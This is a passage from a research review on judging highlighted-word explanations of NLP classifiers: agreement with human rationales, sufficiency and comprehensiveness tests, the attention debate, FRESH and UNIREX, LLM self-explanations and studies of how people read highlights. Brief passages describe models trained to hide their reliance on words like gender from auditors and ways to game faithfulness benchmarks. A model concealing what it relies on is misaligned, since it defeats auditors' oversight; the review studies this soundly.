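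Carton and colleagues also deleted marked words at random and found that rationales for film reviews and similar texts tend to be redundant. Overlap scores can therefore penalize a faithful highlight. If an annotator marks eight equally long phrases of praise and a classifier needs only two of them, a highlight of those two has perfect precision but a recall of 1/4, which gives a token F1 of 0.40. Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot simply treat human rationales as a gold standard.

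### How instructions change the marks

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested whether the wording of the task affects which words people mark. Crowd workers marked 100 short film-review texts and 100 CoS-E questions, each under seven sets of instructions, with three workers for each set. Some instructions asked for words that "support" the answer, and others for words "critical for predicting" it. Two sets also included worked examples. The most precise set asked workers to mark a word only if removing it would make them less confident in the answer.

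For the film reviews, workers marked 21% of the words under the removal instruction, but 45% after seeing examples that covered whole phrases. Workers also agreed with each other most under the removal instruction, while showing them worked examples did not improve agreement. On CoS-E, the share of marked words varied almost as much, from 20% to 43%, but most of the agreement patterns did not recur.

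The instructions also affected which attribution method looked best. Chiang and Lee used kappa to measure how well five methods agreed with the marks on the film reviews. Integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.47, on marks from the removal instruction. It fell to 0.34 on marks from the phrase examples, behind a plain gradient method at 0.41. The classifier and the methods were the same in both comparisons.

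The method that deletes each word and measures the effect on the classifier scored only 0.34 against these marks, although the removal instruction might be expected to favour it. The workers were imagining how a deletion would affect their own confidence rather than the classifier's.

Researchers often cannot check what annotators were told. According to Chiang and Lee, ERASER's documentation omits the detailed instructions for the three datasets that DeYoung and colleagues had people mark, and the sources for the other four give little information about the annotators. The choice of workers matters too. When Chiang and Lee accepted any worker with a past approval rate above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E responses had no words marked, although the instructions said blank responses would be rejected.

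### The same label for different reasons

Careful annotators with identical instructions can agree on a label but mark different words as the reason for it. Jakobsen and colleagues give the example of a question about where one would find people standing in a line outside. Annotators might all choose "bus depot", one because of "people standing" and another because of "a line outside".

Researchers recruited 744 people in six groups, combining two age ranges with three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). For each text, one member of each group chose a label and then marked words. The researchers compared marks only for texts where all six people had chosen the same label, which left between 152 and 209 texts in each of three datasets. In the two sentiment datasets, young Black annotators' marks overlapped least with those of the other groups.

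Jakobsen and colleagues also compared the marks with rationales from 16 models. For sentiment, the models' rationales generally matched older annotators better than younger ones, although young White annotators were an exception in one dataset. The average token F1 was 0.29, with a modest average gap of about 0.05 between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. A model that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily match that group's marks, so accuracy figures would not show these differences between groups.

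People may mark different words even when they share a reason. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators received 201 e-SNLI examples, each with a written explanation of its label, and marked the words that supported the explanation. Their marks had an IOU of 0.89 with each other, but only 0.66 and 0.71 with the original e-SNLI highlights. High agreement within one small team therefore does not guarantee that other annotators would choose the same words.

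A person's own reasons can change too. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had the same annotators judge a statement once against a text and once against a picture, and explain each answer in writing. Of 850 such pairs of answers, taken from examples where the pattern of disagreement had shifted, 157 had the same label but a different reason. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) uses the VariErrNLI dataset, in which four annotators explained every label they thought possible for about 500 sentence pairs. They then judged whether each explanation supported its label, which helps separate real differences of opinion from mistakes.

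Fewer datasets keep marked words from several people. Besides HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues use HateBRXplain, which has 7,000 Portuguese comments on Brazilian politicians. Two experts marked each comment, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the words. *X-MuTeST* (2026) provides hate speech data in several languages, with three annotators' marks for each post.

Researchers usually merge such marks before scoring a model. Suppose one annotator of the DVD review marks "dull", a second marks "dull" and "wasted", and a third marks "dull story" and "wasted cast". A majority vote keeps "dull" and "wasted", the union keeps all four words, and the intersection keeps only "dull". *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) uses both union and intersection. A "soft" rationale gives each word the share of annotators who marked it, so "dull" gets 1, "wasted" gets 2/3,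 and "story" and "cast" get 1/3 each. In one of Muscato and colleagues' comparisons on the Portuguese comments, a model trained on majority marks had a token F1 of 0.75 and one trained on the union had 0.56, although both classified about 90% of the comments correctly.

Higher agreement among annotators does not always mean that a dataset represents readers better. *X-MuTeST* reports that its first agreement scores were too low, so the annotators attended more guidance sessions and marked the posts again. Agreement rose, but this may mean only that the annotators had learned to apply the same rules. *Learning to Explain* reports an alpha of 0.84 for film reviews, but its two annotators were checking rationales that a language model had already proposed. People who start from the same suggestion are less likely to disagree than people who mark a text from scratch.

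### Human rationales as the "true" answer

An agreement score measures how closely a rationale resembles the marks of particular people who followed particular instructions. It only estimates what other readers will find convincing, since they may have different expertise or accept highlights on words they would not have marked themselves. The estimate still has some value. DeYoung and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Strout, Zhang and Mooney in which people preferred the rationales of a model trained on human rationales to those of the same model trained without them. For subjective tasks, Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend comparing a model's explanation with several valid human explanations, because using a single reference counts other reasonable views as errors.

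Agreement scores do not measure faithfulness, but the usual vocabulary makes this easy to forget. Resck and colleagues call human rationales "ground truth" explanations, and Mathew and colleagues call their averaged marks "ground truth attention". These terms are harmless when the aim is to train a classifier to rely on the words people choose, but misleading when a researcher concludes that an attribution method reveals a model's reasons because its output matches the marks. DeYoung and colleagues warn that such agreement does not establish whether the model relied on those words.

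*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, identifies the assumption behind this mistake, which is that an accurate model must be using the intended reasons. The newsgroup classifier was 94% accurate, yet it relied on the word "Posting", which no annotator would have marked as evidence of atheism. An attribution method that correctly identified that word would have lost points for doing so.

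A researcher who chose a method by its agreement with human rationales could therefore pick one that conceals shortcuts. On ERASER's film reviews, attention weights matched human rationales better than LIME did, with an AUPRC of 0.42 against 0.28, but LIME did better on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness.

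## Computational tests of whether a rationale reflects the model

Tests of faithfulness examine the model itself, unlike agreement scores. A researcher edits the text based on the rationale, runs the model again and records how much its output changes.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues adapted sufficiency and comprehensiveness from earlier work for the ERASER benchmark. If x is the full text, r the rationale and y the label that the model predicts from the full text, then

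sufficiency = p(y|x) − p(y|r)

comprehensiveness = p(y|x) − p(y|x without r)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to label y given input x. If the model relies on the rationale, it should stay almost as confident when it receives only the rationale, so a low sufficiency score is good, despite the name. It should lose confidence when the rationale is removed, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident without the rationale.

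Take the DVD review again, with a new set of invented numbers. The classifier is 95% confident that the full review is negative.

| Words in the highlight | Confidence with only these words | Confidence without them | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DVD" | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04 | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 |
| "dull", "wasted" | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.95 − 0.58 = 0.37 | 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 |

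The convincing words fail both tests. Given only these words, the classifier assigns nearly equal probabilities to the classes, and deleting them lowers its confidence by only two percentage points.

A rationale can also pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the review also contained "straight to video", and the classifier treated that phrase just like "DVD". Then "DVD" alone would still be enough for a confident prediction, but deleting it would change almost nothing. Conversely, deleting "not" from "not a good film" may reverse the prediction, even though "not" alone gives the classifier little basis for one.

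A rationale's length also affects its score. A highlight that covers the whole review gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, because nothing is missing. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compare rationales of equal length. They either select as many words as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also score words in random order, because removing any words may lower a model's confidence. On ERASER's film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and random words 0.06. These tests can detect little when a model has learned little from the texts. On the medical trial reports, where the classifier performed poorly, LIME scored 0.006 and random words −0.001.

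### Cut-up texts

Keeping only the rationale turns the review into the single word "DVD", and removing it leaves a sentence that breaks off after "now on". The classifier saw no reviews like these in training, so its confidence may fall because the text is strange, even if the missing word was unimportant. Researchers call such texts *out of distribution*, and the main objection to both tests is that they rely on them. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) describes a related bias. Testers often replace the deleted words with a neutral filler, which favours attribution methods that pick words whose numerical representations are far from the filler's.

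The same weakness lets developers improve these scores artificially. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), named after the rule that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it, presents methods for doing so. Ordinary users never enter cut-up reviews, so a developer can change how a classifier handles them without affecting any other prediction. For example, the DVD classifier could have an extra rule for texts with gaps that returns 95% negative if "dull" is present and 50% if it is missing. The highlight on "dull" and "wasted" would then score 0 for sufficiency and 0.45 for comprehensiveness, although "DVD" would still decide every real review.

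One solution is to delete the supposedly important words from the training texts as well, train a new model on what remains, and see how much worse it does. Texts with gaps are normal for this new model. But as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out, the result no longer concerns the model that people use. The test also cannot distinguish an unfaithful explanation from redundant data. If every "DVD" were removed from the training reviews, the new classifier might learn to use "video" and do just as well, and a correct highlight on "DVD" would appear wrong.

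Another fix is to add copies of the training texts with random words masked, so that the masked texts used in testing resemble the model's training data. Only developers who control the training can do this. Others can train a separate evaluator on masked texts and measure how well it predicts the label from the rationale alone, but this measures how informative the words are, not whether the original model used them.

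*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) partly erases words instead of deleting them. A network represents each word as a list of numbers. If an attribution method gives "DVD" an importance of 0.9, the paper's version of sufficiency keeps each of the word's numbers with a probability of 0.9 and sets the others to zero. Its version of comprehensiveness keeps each number with a probability of 0.1. An unimportant word such as "now" is mostly erased in the sufficiency test and mostly kept in the comprehensiveness test. Every word's score therefore affects the result, whereas the ordinary tests use the scores only to select words. Half-erased words still do not appear in the classifier's training data, so this method probably reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs without removing it.

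Another kind of test checks whether similar texts, such as a sentence and its translation, get similar explanations, without deleting anything. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* objects that a model may have learned different shortcuts in different languages, in which case faithful explanations should differ.

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* recommends treating sufficiency and comprehensiveness as specific diagnostic tests, to use alongside others. Deletion produces unnatural texts and can remove useful context, and each test detects only one kind of dependence. One of its studies examined whether highlights reveal when a language model has used a document supplied with a question. Highlights that scored well for faithfulness did not necessarily reveal this.

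### The dispute over attention

A similar disagreement about fair tests had already arisen over attention weights. Jain and Wallace reported in 2019 that attention agreed poorly with gradients and with the effects of deleting words, although those two measures agreed well with each other. They also argued that if very different weights lead to the same prediction, as in their example of shifting the weight from "waste" to "was", the original weights cannot be the only explanation for it.

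Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had obtained the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them and treated each as an independent number. A trained network calculates its weights from the text and might never produce the alternatives. The objection resembles the one to cut-up texts, because in both cases the experimenter puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that such alternative weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones.

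Pruthi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, agreed that nobody would rely on attention weights the model does not produce, so they trained models to give little attention to the words they were actually using. An auditor who checked the attention weights to see whether such a model relied on gender could clear a model that did. The result shows that a model can predict well while paying little attention to the words it relies on, so an audit needs more evidence than the weights alone. It doesn't show that attention is misleading in ordinary models, which haven't been trained this way.

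ERASER's results suggest that attention often looks more faithful than it is, even when nobody intends to deceive. As on the film reviews, attention weights agreed with human rationales better than LIME did on four of the other six datasets, while LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all six. The contrast was greatest on the medical trial reports, where attention had an AUPRC of 0.51, against 0.01 for both LIME and a random ordering, yet deleting the words with the most attention had no effect on the model's confidence. That classifier performed poorly, so the example is limited evidence.

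### Designing models for both properties

Jain, Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter then worked together on a classifier that did not depend on attention being faithful. Their paper, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), explains one reason why attention maps mislead. In modern networks, the representation of each word contains information from the words around it. A large weight on "was" may therefore reflect information from "waste", in which case highlighting "was" gives a false impression.

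Their system, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score the words by any method, such as attention or gradients.
2. Extract the top-scoring words, or the best continuous passage, from every text and throw the rest away.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever receives the extracts.

The scores in the first step need not be faithful to anything, because the new classifier receives only the words they select. Readers who see the extract therefore know exactly which words the classifier received. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's system offers a similar guarantee, but it trains its generator and encoder together, which makes the results unstable. On short film-review sentences, its score ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the random starting point, while FRESH stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The table gives each system's best average F1 score for predicting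 labels.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Classifier with full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Medical trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Discarding most of the text costs little accuracy on long documents and more on single sentences, where 20% may be three or four words.

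Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't explain why the system extracted these words or how the new classifier uses them. The extraction step also reads the full text, so FRESH does not rule out the problem in the "Iran" example. The guarantee also covers only the new classifier. If a company already uses the classifier from the first step, FRESH replaces that classifier and does not explain it.

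Extracts that guarantee faithfulness in this limited sense can also be reasonably plausible, as Jain and colleagues found in a small user study, but nothing in the design aims for plausibility. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, train for both properties at once. One network classifies the full text and another, the extractor, scores its words. Training minimises

cost = classification error + α₁ × (comprehensiveness penalty) + α₂ × (sufficiency penalty) + α₃ × (disagreement with human rationales)

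The comprehensiveness penalty grows if the classifier does well without the highlighted words, and the sufficiency penalty grows if it does badly with only those words. The α weights set how much each aim counts. When the two networks are fully separate, human rationales train the extractor, and the two faithfulness penalties train the classifier. In the DVD example, the extractor would learn to mark "dull" and "wasted", and the penalties would then make the highlight faithful by training the classifier to depend on those words.

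Chan and colleagues include cut-up texts throughout the classifier's training, which answers much of the main objection to the tests. But they train it on the same two measures that they later use to evaluate it, so it could learn to keep the penalties low on texts with gaps while still using "DVD" in complete reviews.

Across five datasets, the versions trained for both properties beat the strongest comparable method by over 30% on a score that combines faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy. This score scales each method's results between the worst and best in the comparison, so the size of the gain depends on which methods were included. On the separate scores, which are more informative, a version trained only for agreement with people had the highest plausibility and accuracy but the worst faithfulness of the methods that used human rationales. Adding the faithfulness penalties raised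 faithfulness to a moderate level, while plausibility and accuracy stayed at or near the top.

In another experiment, Chan and colleagues fixed the highlights in advance and trained only the classifier to depend on them. Comprehensiveness was 0.23 when the highlights were human rationales and 0.24 when they were the words people had left unmarked. Accuracy was also about the same, at 93.8% and 93.5% respectively. Only sufficiency was clearly worse with the unmarked words, at 0.36 instead of 0.25. A developer can thus make a classifier depend on words that readers consider irrelevant almost as easily as on the words they would choose. Highlights from integrated gradients scored better than either on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

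Resck and colleagues, who train only the classifier, give it the human rationales as short texts of their own, besides the usual training texts. An extra cost term rewards the classifier for giving the correct label a higher score when it receives the human rationale than when it receives random words from the same text. The full cost is

cost = w₁ × (classification error) + w₂ × (rationale term), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

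A search procedure tries 30 different weights in the main experiment, and the developer picks a compromise from the resulting classifiers. The table compares the chosen classifiers on HateXplain with the same classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Resck and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so an increase in any column is an improvement.

| Classifier | Accuracy (points) | AUPRC (points) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
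|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (small neural network) | −0.8 | +1.1 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| BERT-Mini (smaller neural network) | −0.8 | +2.5 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Word-frequency classifier | −9.4 | +7.0 | +0.13 | −0.10 |

Agreement with people improved in all nine combinations of classifier and dataset, but by less than one point in five of them. Accuracy rose slightly in five of the nine cases and fell noticeably only for the word-frequency classifier on HateXplain. The average gains were small partly because many explanations were already good. About half of the best-explained posts had a perfect AUPRC before the extra training, and without those posts DistilBERT's gain was 3.3 points.

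Sufficiency improved much more than comprehensiveness declined, and Resck and colleagues conclude that the explanations stayed faithful. However, the extra training shows the classifier rationales without the surrounding text, as the sufficiency test does, so some of the improvement may come from practice with short extracts. That part would be weak evidence of how the classifier treats a full post. Comprehensiveness fell slightly in six of the nine cases, which fits this interpretation, because if the classifier had come to depend more on the marked words, removing them should hurt its predictions more.

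### Language models as test subjects

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual tests rest on assumptions, identified by Jacovi and Goldberg, that large language models violate.

Random variation complicates these tests, because a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt on different runs. If its label changes in 5% of cases even when the text is unchanged, a change after deleting the rationale is weaker evidence that the model used it. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to measure this variation instead of relying on a single run.

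Language models also react to changes that people would consider trivial, such as a missing comma or changed capitalization. Deleting a rationale alters a text's spacing and punctuation along with its meaning, so a tester can't be sure which change affected the answer. Asking the model for an explanation can also affect its answer. If a deletion makes the text sound unnatural, the model may refuse to answer.

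A model's stored knowledge also makes deletion tests harder to interpret. A model asked whether a passage supports the claim that Cairo is the capital of Egypt may answer correctly even with the key sentence deleted, because it learned the fact in training. Models have also continued to predict a sentiment after researchers removed every word that expressed one. Herrewijnen and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust deletion tests, but they also accept that an unchanged answer can be evidence against the explanation. These views are compatible. If the answer stays the same without the cited words, the model did not need them, and an explanation that presents them as essential is wrong. But the test doesn't show what the model used instead, or whether it uses the cited words when they are present.

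These problems affect *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024), which tested four open-weight language models (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mixtral) on two tasks. The models judged the sentiment of short film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian, and decided whether news articles contained particular signs of forced labour, such as physical and sexual violence or the abuse of workers' vulnerability. When a model classified a text correctly, Brandl and Eberle asked it to list the words that supported its answer.

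Brandl and Eberle compared these self-explanations with human rationales and with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, an attribution method that passes the model's output score back through the network, layer by layer, until every input word has a share. Without a limit, the models listed about 80% of the words in a sentence, while people had marked about 30%. For the film reviews, they therefore told the models to list no more words than people had marked, and took the same number of top-scoring words from the attribution method.

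On the English sentences, the kappa between self-explanations and human rationales was 0.53 to 0.60 for three models and 0.32 to 0.35 for Mixtral. For Llama 3.1, it was also above 0.5 in Danish and Italian. For the news articles, agreement depended on the sign of forced labour. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 for physical and sexual violence, where words such as "harassment" are easy to spot, but only from 0.06 to 0.16 for the abuse of vulnerability. The attribution method's choices barely matched the human rationales on either task and had little in common with the self-explanations.

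To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the selected words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell, which is in effect comprehensiveness. All three kinds of rationale did about equally well. Whether self-explanations were more faithful than attribution depended on the task and the model. They conclude that self-explanations are good explanations for text classification, since they match human rationales better without being less faithful.

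The equal scores are somewhat suspicious. The people who marked the human rationales knew nothing about these models, yet the words they marked scored as well as the models' own explanations. The self-explanations and the attribution method also scored equally well, despite selecting largely different words. Perhaps the models used both sets of words, so masking either one had a similar effect. Or the test may have been unable to tell good rationales from mediocre ones. Brandl and Eberle provide some support for this second possibility. They investigated why masking the attribution method's words had so little effect, and found that the words it ranked highest usually came from the task instructions, such as the question or the definition of forced labour, which the masking had left intact.

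The study also covers only correct answers, so it cannot show whether self-explanations stay as faithful when the model is wrong. A convincing but unfaithful rationale would do the most harm in those cases. The film-review sentences come from a well-known dataset that the models had probably seen in training, perhaps along with explanations.

### Whether the two properties rise together

Whether plausibility and faithfulness improve together seems to depend on what a developer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked language models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. If the decision does change, the edit has altered something the model relies on. The study reports that larger models succeeded more often and that their edits focused more on the words in human rationales. Plausibility and faithfulness rose together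 in this case, perhaps because more capable models rely more on evidence that people consider relevant. But when a prompt guided the models with rationales, the edits became smaller and agreed better with people while changing the models' decisions less often, so the explanations became more plausible without becoming more faithful.

The form of the highlight also affects how well it does on these tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares highlights of single words with highlights that link pairs of words or phrases. For a claim about the Rodney King riots, a phrase highlight might connect "the most populous county in the USA" in the claim to "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. Linked phrases did best on most of the properties tested, but with a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with people.

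The most detailed evidence of a conflict comes from explanations written in a different language from the text. Companies often want English explanations of decisions about Hindi or Chinese texts, because their analysts work in English. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) translated texts from e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. They asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B to label each text, copy the passages that supported the label word for word, and write a short explanation. The explanation had to be in the language of the text in one condition and in English in the other. The copied passages stayed in the language of the text in both conditions, so the same tests applied.

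Their measures count changes of label instead of drops in confidence. Comprehensiveness is the share of texts whose label changes when the passages are masked, and sufficiency is the share whose label stays the same when everything else is masked. Higher is better for both, so their sufficiency runs in the opposite direction from ERASER's. These are some of the results for Qwen:

| Task and language of the text | Language of the explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Token F1 with human rationales |
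|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Hindi | Hindi | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| e-SNLI, Hindi | English | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| FEVER, Hindi | Hindi | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| FEVER, Hindi | English | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| HateXplain, Bengali | Bengali | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| HateXplain, Bengali | English | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Switching to English lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. Nineteen of the drops in comprehensiveness were statistically significant. Agreement with human rationales rose in 12 of the 16 combinations for e-SNLI and FEVER, but in only four of the eight for HateXplain. The labels were almost equally accurate in both conditions, so the models' comprehension of the texts had not declined.

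The language of the explanation could affect the passages the model copied because the instruction to write in English was in the prompt from the start. Having the model write the explanation before copying the passages made no significant difference. The wording of the prompt did not explain the results either. For Qwen on the Hindi e-SNLI texts, the gap in comprehensiveness was 0.26, while comprehensiveness varied by only about 0.03 across five paraphrases of the same prompt.

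In one example, a Hindi text stated that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. The task was to decide whether this implied that she used an umbrella because of the rain. The model's Hindi explanation cited both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changed the label. Its English explanation read well but cited only the rain, and masking that did not change the label. Agreement with the human rationale also fell, from 0.67 to 0.50, so the example illustrates the loss of faithfulness better than it does the trade-off.

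Banerjee and colleagues argue that the English condition leads models to select passages that work as tidy summaries but that the decision does not depend on. They recommend testing explanations in the language of the text and treating English explanations as summaries for communication.

Another possible explanation for these figures is that the models were less sensitive to gaps when the prompt asked for English. Lower comprehensiveness and higher sufficiency both mean that the label changed less often after masking, whichever words the researchers had masked. With Chinese FEVER texts and Chinese explanations, Qwen changed its label in 93% of cases when the cited passages were missing and in 88% when it received only those passages. A model that changes its answer almost every time may be reacting to the gaps themselves. Masking random words in both conditions, like the random baseline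 in ERASER, would help separate the two explanations. Without this test, the change in the cited passages is better established than the size of the loss in faithfulness.

On hate speech, plausibility and faithfulness often fell together. One Chinese post used a slur for a group of people, called them trash and told them to leave the city. When Llama explained its label in Chinese, it cited the slur, and masking the cited words changed the label from "hate speech" to "offensive". When it explained in English, it cited the rest of the insult but not the slur. Masking those words did not change the label, and agreement with the human rationale dropped from 0.80 to 0.40. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that, for Qwen, both properties declined in 51% of HateXplain cases and 22% of e-SNLI cases.

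## How people read and rate highlighted words

Computational tests don't measure how readers interpret highlighted words. To learn that, researchers have to show people the highlights and ask what they make of them.

### Misreading the colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed each of 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews, supposedly classified by a sentiment model. Every word had a red background, and a stronger red meant the word had mattered more. The workers rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it had been to the model. The researchers had chosen the strength of the red at random, separately for each worker, so long words were no more likely to have a strong red than short ones. If people had judged only by the colours, a word's length would not have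 affected its rating.

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, possibly because longer words have larger coloured boxes, and then fell. Words in long sentences received lower ratings, and ratings rose slowly over the 150 sentences. Workers judged colours relative to each other, so a word in the same shade received a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker.

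Workers' own opinions also affected the ratings. They gave strongly positive or negative words higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. One worker rated a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because it was unclear why punctuation would matter. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people partly replace the question of what mattered to the model with the easier question of what would matter to them.

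Two further studies tested how general these effects are. In the first, 25 German speakers rated words in German sentences for a supposed fact-checking model. In the second, 60 people rated words in English reviews, and this time the colours came from integrated gradients applied to a real sentiment classifier. Only word length distorted people's ratings in all three studies. The evidence for an effect of emotional words is weaker, because the effect did not recur with integrated gradients and the German study did not test it. Schuff and colleagues also found that bar charts removed the effect of word length, and that adjusting the colours to offset predicted misreadings reduced the drift over time.

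A word's neighbours also affect how important it looks. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences. They analysed the responses of 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw scores from SHAP, another attribution method. With random scores, a moderately coloured word, such as "York" in their example "in New York since", looked more important if the word before it was darker and the two formed a phrase. A darker neighbour that was unrelated, such as "since", made the word look less important.

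With SHAP scores, both effects came from the word on the right within a phrase. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other. The effect of word length appeared again with both kinds of score. They present their results as proof that such distortions exist in one common setting, where lay readers see English text with coloured words, and do not assume the details will hold elsewhere.

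These distortions matter even when a highlight is faithful. If a faithful highlight gives "DVD" and "wasted" the same strong red, a reader may still conclude that "wasted" mattered more because it is longer and plainly negative, although the capital letters in "DVD" could have the opposite effect. If readers discount words that surprise them, they will form a more plausible account of the classifier than the highlight gives, and no test on the model alone can detect this. Colour was still the main influence on ratings, so people do not ignore what a highlight shows.

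### Choosing the better highlight

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) asked crowd workers to compare highlights from two neural networks trained on Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews. Both networks give each sentence a weight and combine the sentences in those proportions, but only one used human rationales to help learn the weights. Workers saw two copies of a review with its label, each with three sentences highlighted, and either chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label or called the two equal. At least two reliable workers had to agree on each review.

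For the 166 test reviews that both networks had classified correctly, the results were:

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with human rationales vs trained without | 43% | 20% | 36% |
| Trained without human rationales vs random sentences | 57% | 16% | 27% |

Training on human rationales therefore produced highlights that people liked better, though far from always. In the second comparison, random sentences did at least as well as the network's choices in 43% of reviews, which shows how undemanding the task was.

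The network without human rationales tended to pick sentences about the plot. In one positive review, its top choice was about the limits of New York society, while the other network's was "the performances are absolutely breathtaking". The second sentence is clearly the better argument for a positive label. It is harder to tell which sentence better explains its own network's decision, because the plot sentence may well have influenced the result. The workers were not asked to judge this and had no way to do so. They already knew the label was the network's, and they chose the sentence that better justified it.

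Strout and colleagues also looked at the few reviews that both networks got wrong. The network trained on human rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong label. The other network more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct label, which could have alerted a reader to the error. Strout and colleagues consider the sample too small to be conclusive, but the result leads them to ask whether an explanation should support a decision or help people question it. The result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that a system trained to give convincing reasons will also give them for its wrong answers.

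### Guessing the label

A less subjective approach is to have people guess a label from the highlighted words. Jain and colleagues did this to check whether the extracts from FRESH, their system that classifies texts from extracts alone, make sense to people. They took 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC items, in which the task is to decide whether an answer to a question about a passage is true. Three crowd workers saw only the extract from each text. They guessed the label and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and the extract's readability from 1 to 5. The researchers used the majority guess for each item.

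| Extract | Film reviews: correct | Film reviews: confidence | MultiRC: correct | MultiRC: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 99% | 3.44 | 87% | 3.50 |
| FRESH, one passage | 92% | 3.31 | 69% | 2.78 |
| FRESH, scattered words | 87% | 3.23 | 65% | 2.60 |
| Lei and colleagues' system, one passage | 88% | 3.39 | 57% | 2.90 |
| Lei and colleagues' system, scattered words | 84% | 2.97 | 66% | 2.45 |
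| Random passage | 84% | 3.18 | 65% | 2.85 |
| Random scattered words | 65% | 2.09 | 58% | 2.56 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that their extracts are reasonably plausible, and their results for film reviews support this. But people guessed correctly 84% of the time from a random passage of a film review, presumably because reviewers repeat their verdict throughout. On MultiRC, people's accuracy was only four percentage points higher with the best FRESH extracts than with random passages, and they did far better with human rationales.

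Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on MultiRC. People made the fewest correct guesses with continuous passages from Lei and colleagues' system, yet they were slightly more confident with these than with any other extracts except the human rationales. This may be partly because people in both tasks found continuous passages easier to read than scattered words, regardless of who or what had chosen them. For film reviews, they rated the passages from Lei and colleagues' system as more readable than the human rationales, at 4.17 against 3.82. A developer could therefore raise such ratings by highlighting whole phrases, without choosing more relevant words.

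This test resembles the sufficiency test, with a person in place of the classifier. It measures whether people can find the right label from the extract alone, but not whether FRESH's classifier used the words the same way.

In their study of UNIREX, which trains highlights to be both faithful and plausible, Chan and colleagues instead asked people to predict the model's labels, whether or not those labels were right. Five annotators read 50 film-review sentences in full, with some words highlighted, then guessed each label and rated their confidence. In a second study, five annotators also saw the model's label and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlight fitted it. All the highlights for a sentence had the same number of words.

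| Highlight | Correct guesses | Confidence (1–4) | Fit with label (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 3.02 | Not rated |
| Human rationale | 81% | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| UNIREX, separate network scores the words | 84% | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| UNIREX, integrated gradients | 72% | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| SGT+P, earlier method with integrated gradients | 81% | 2.34 | 3.64 |
| A2R+P, system that classifies from selected words | 41% | 2.83 | 2.97 |

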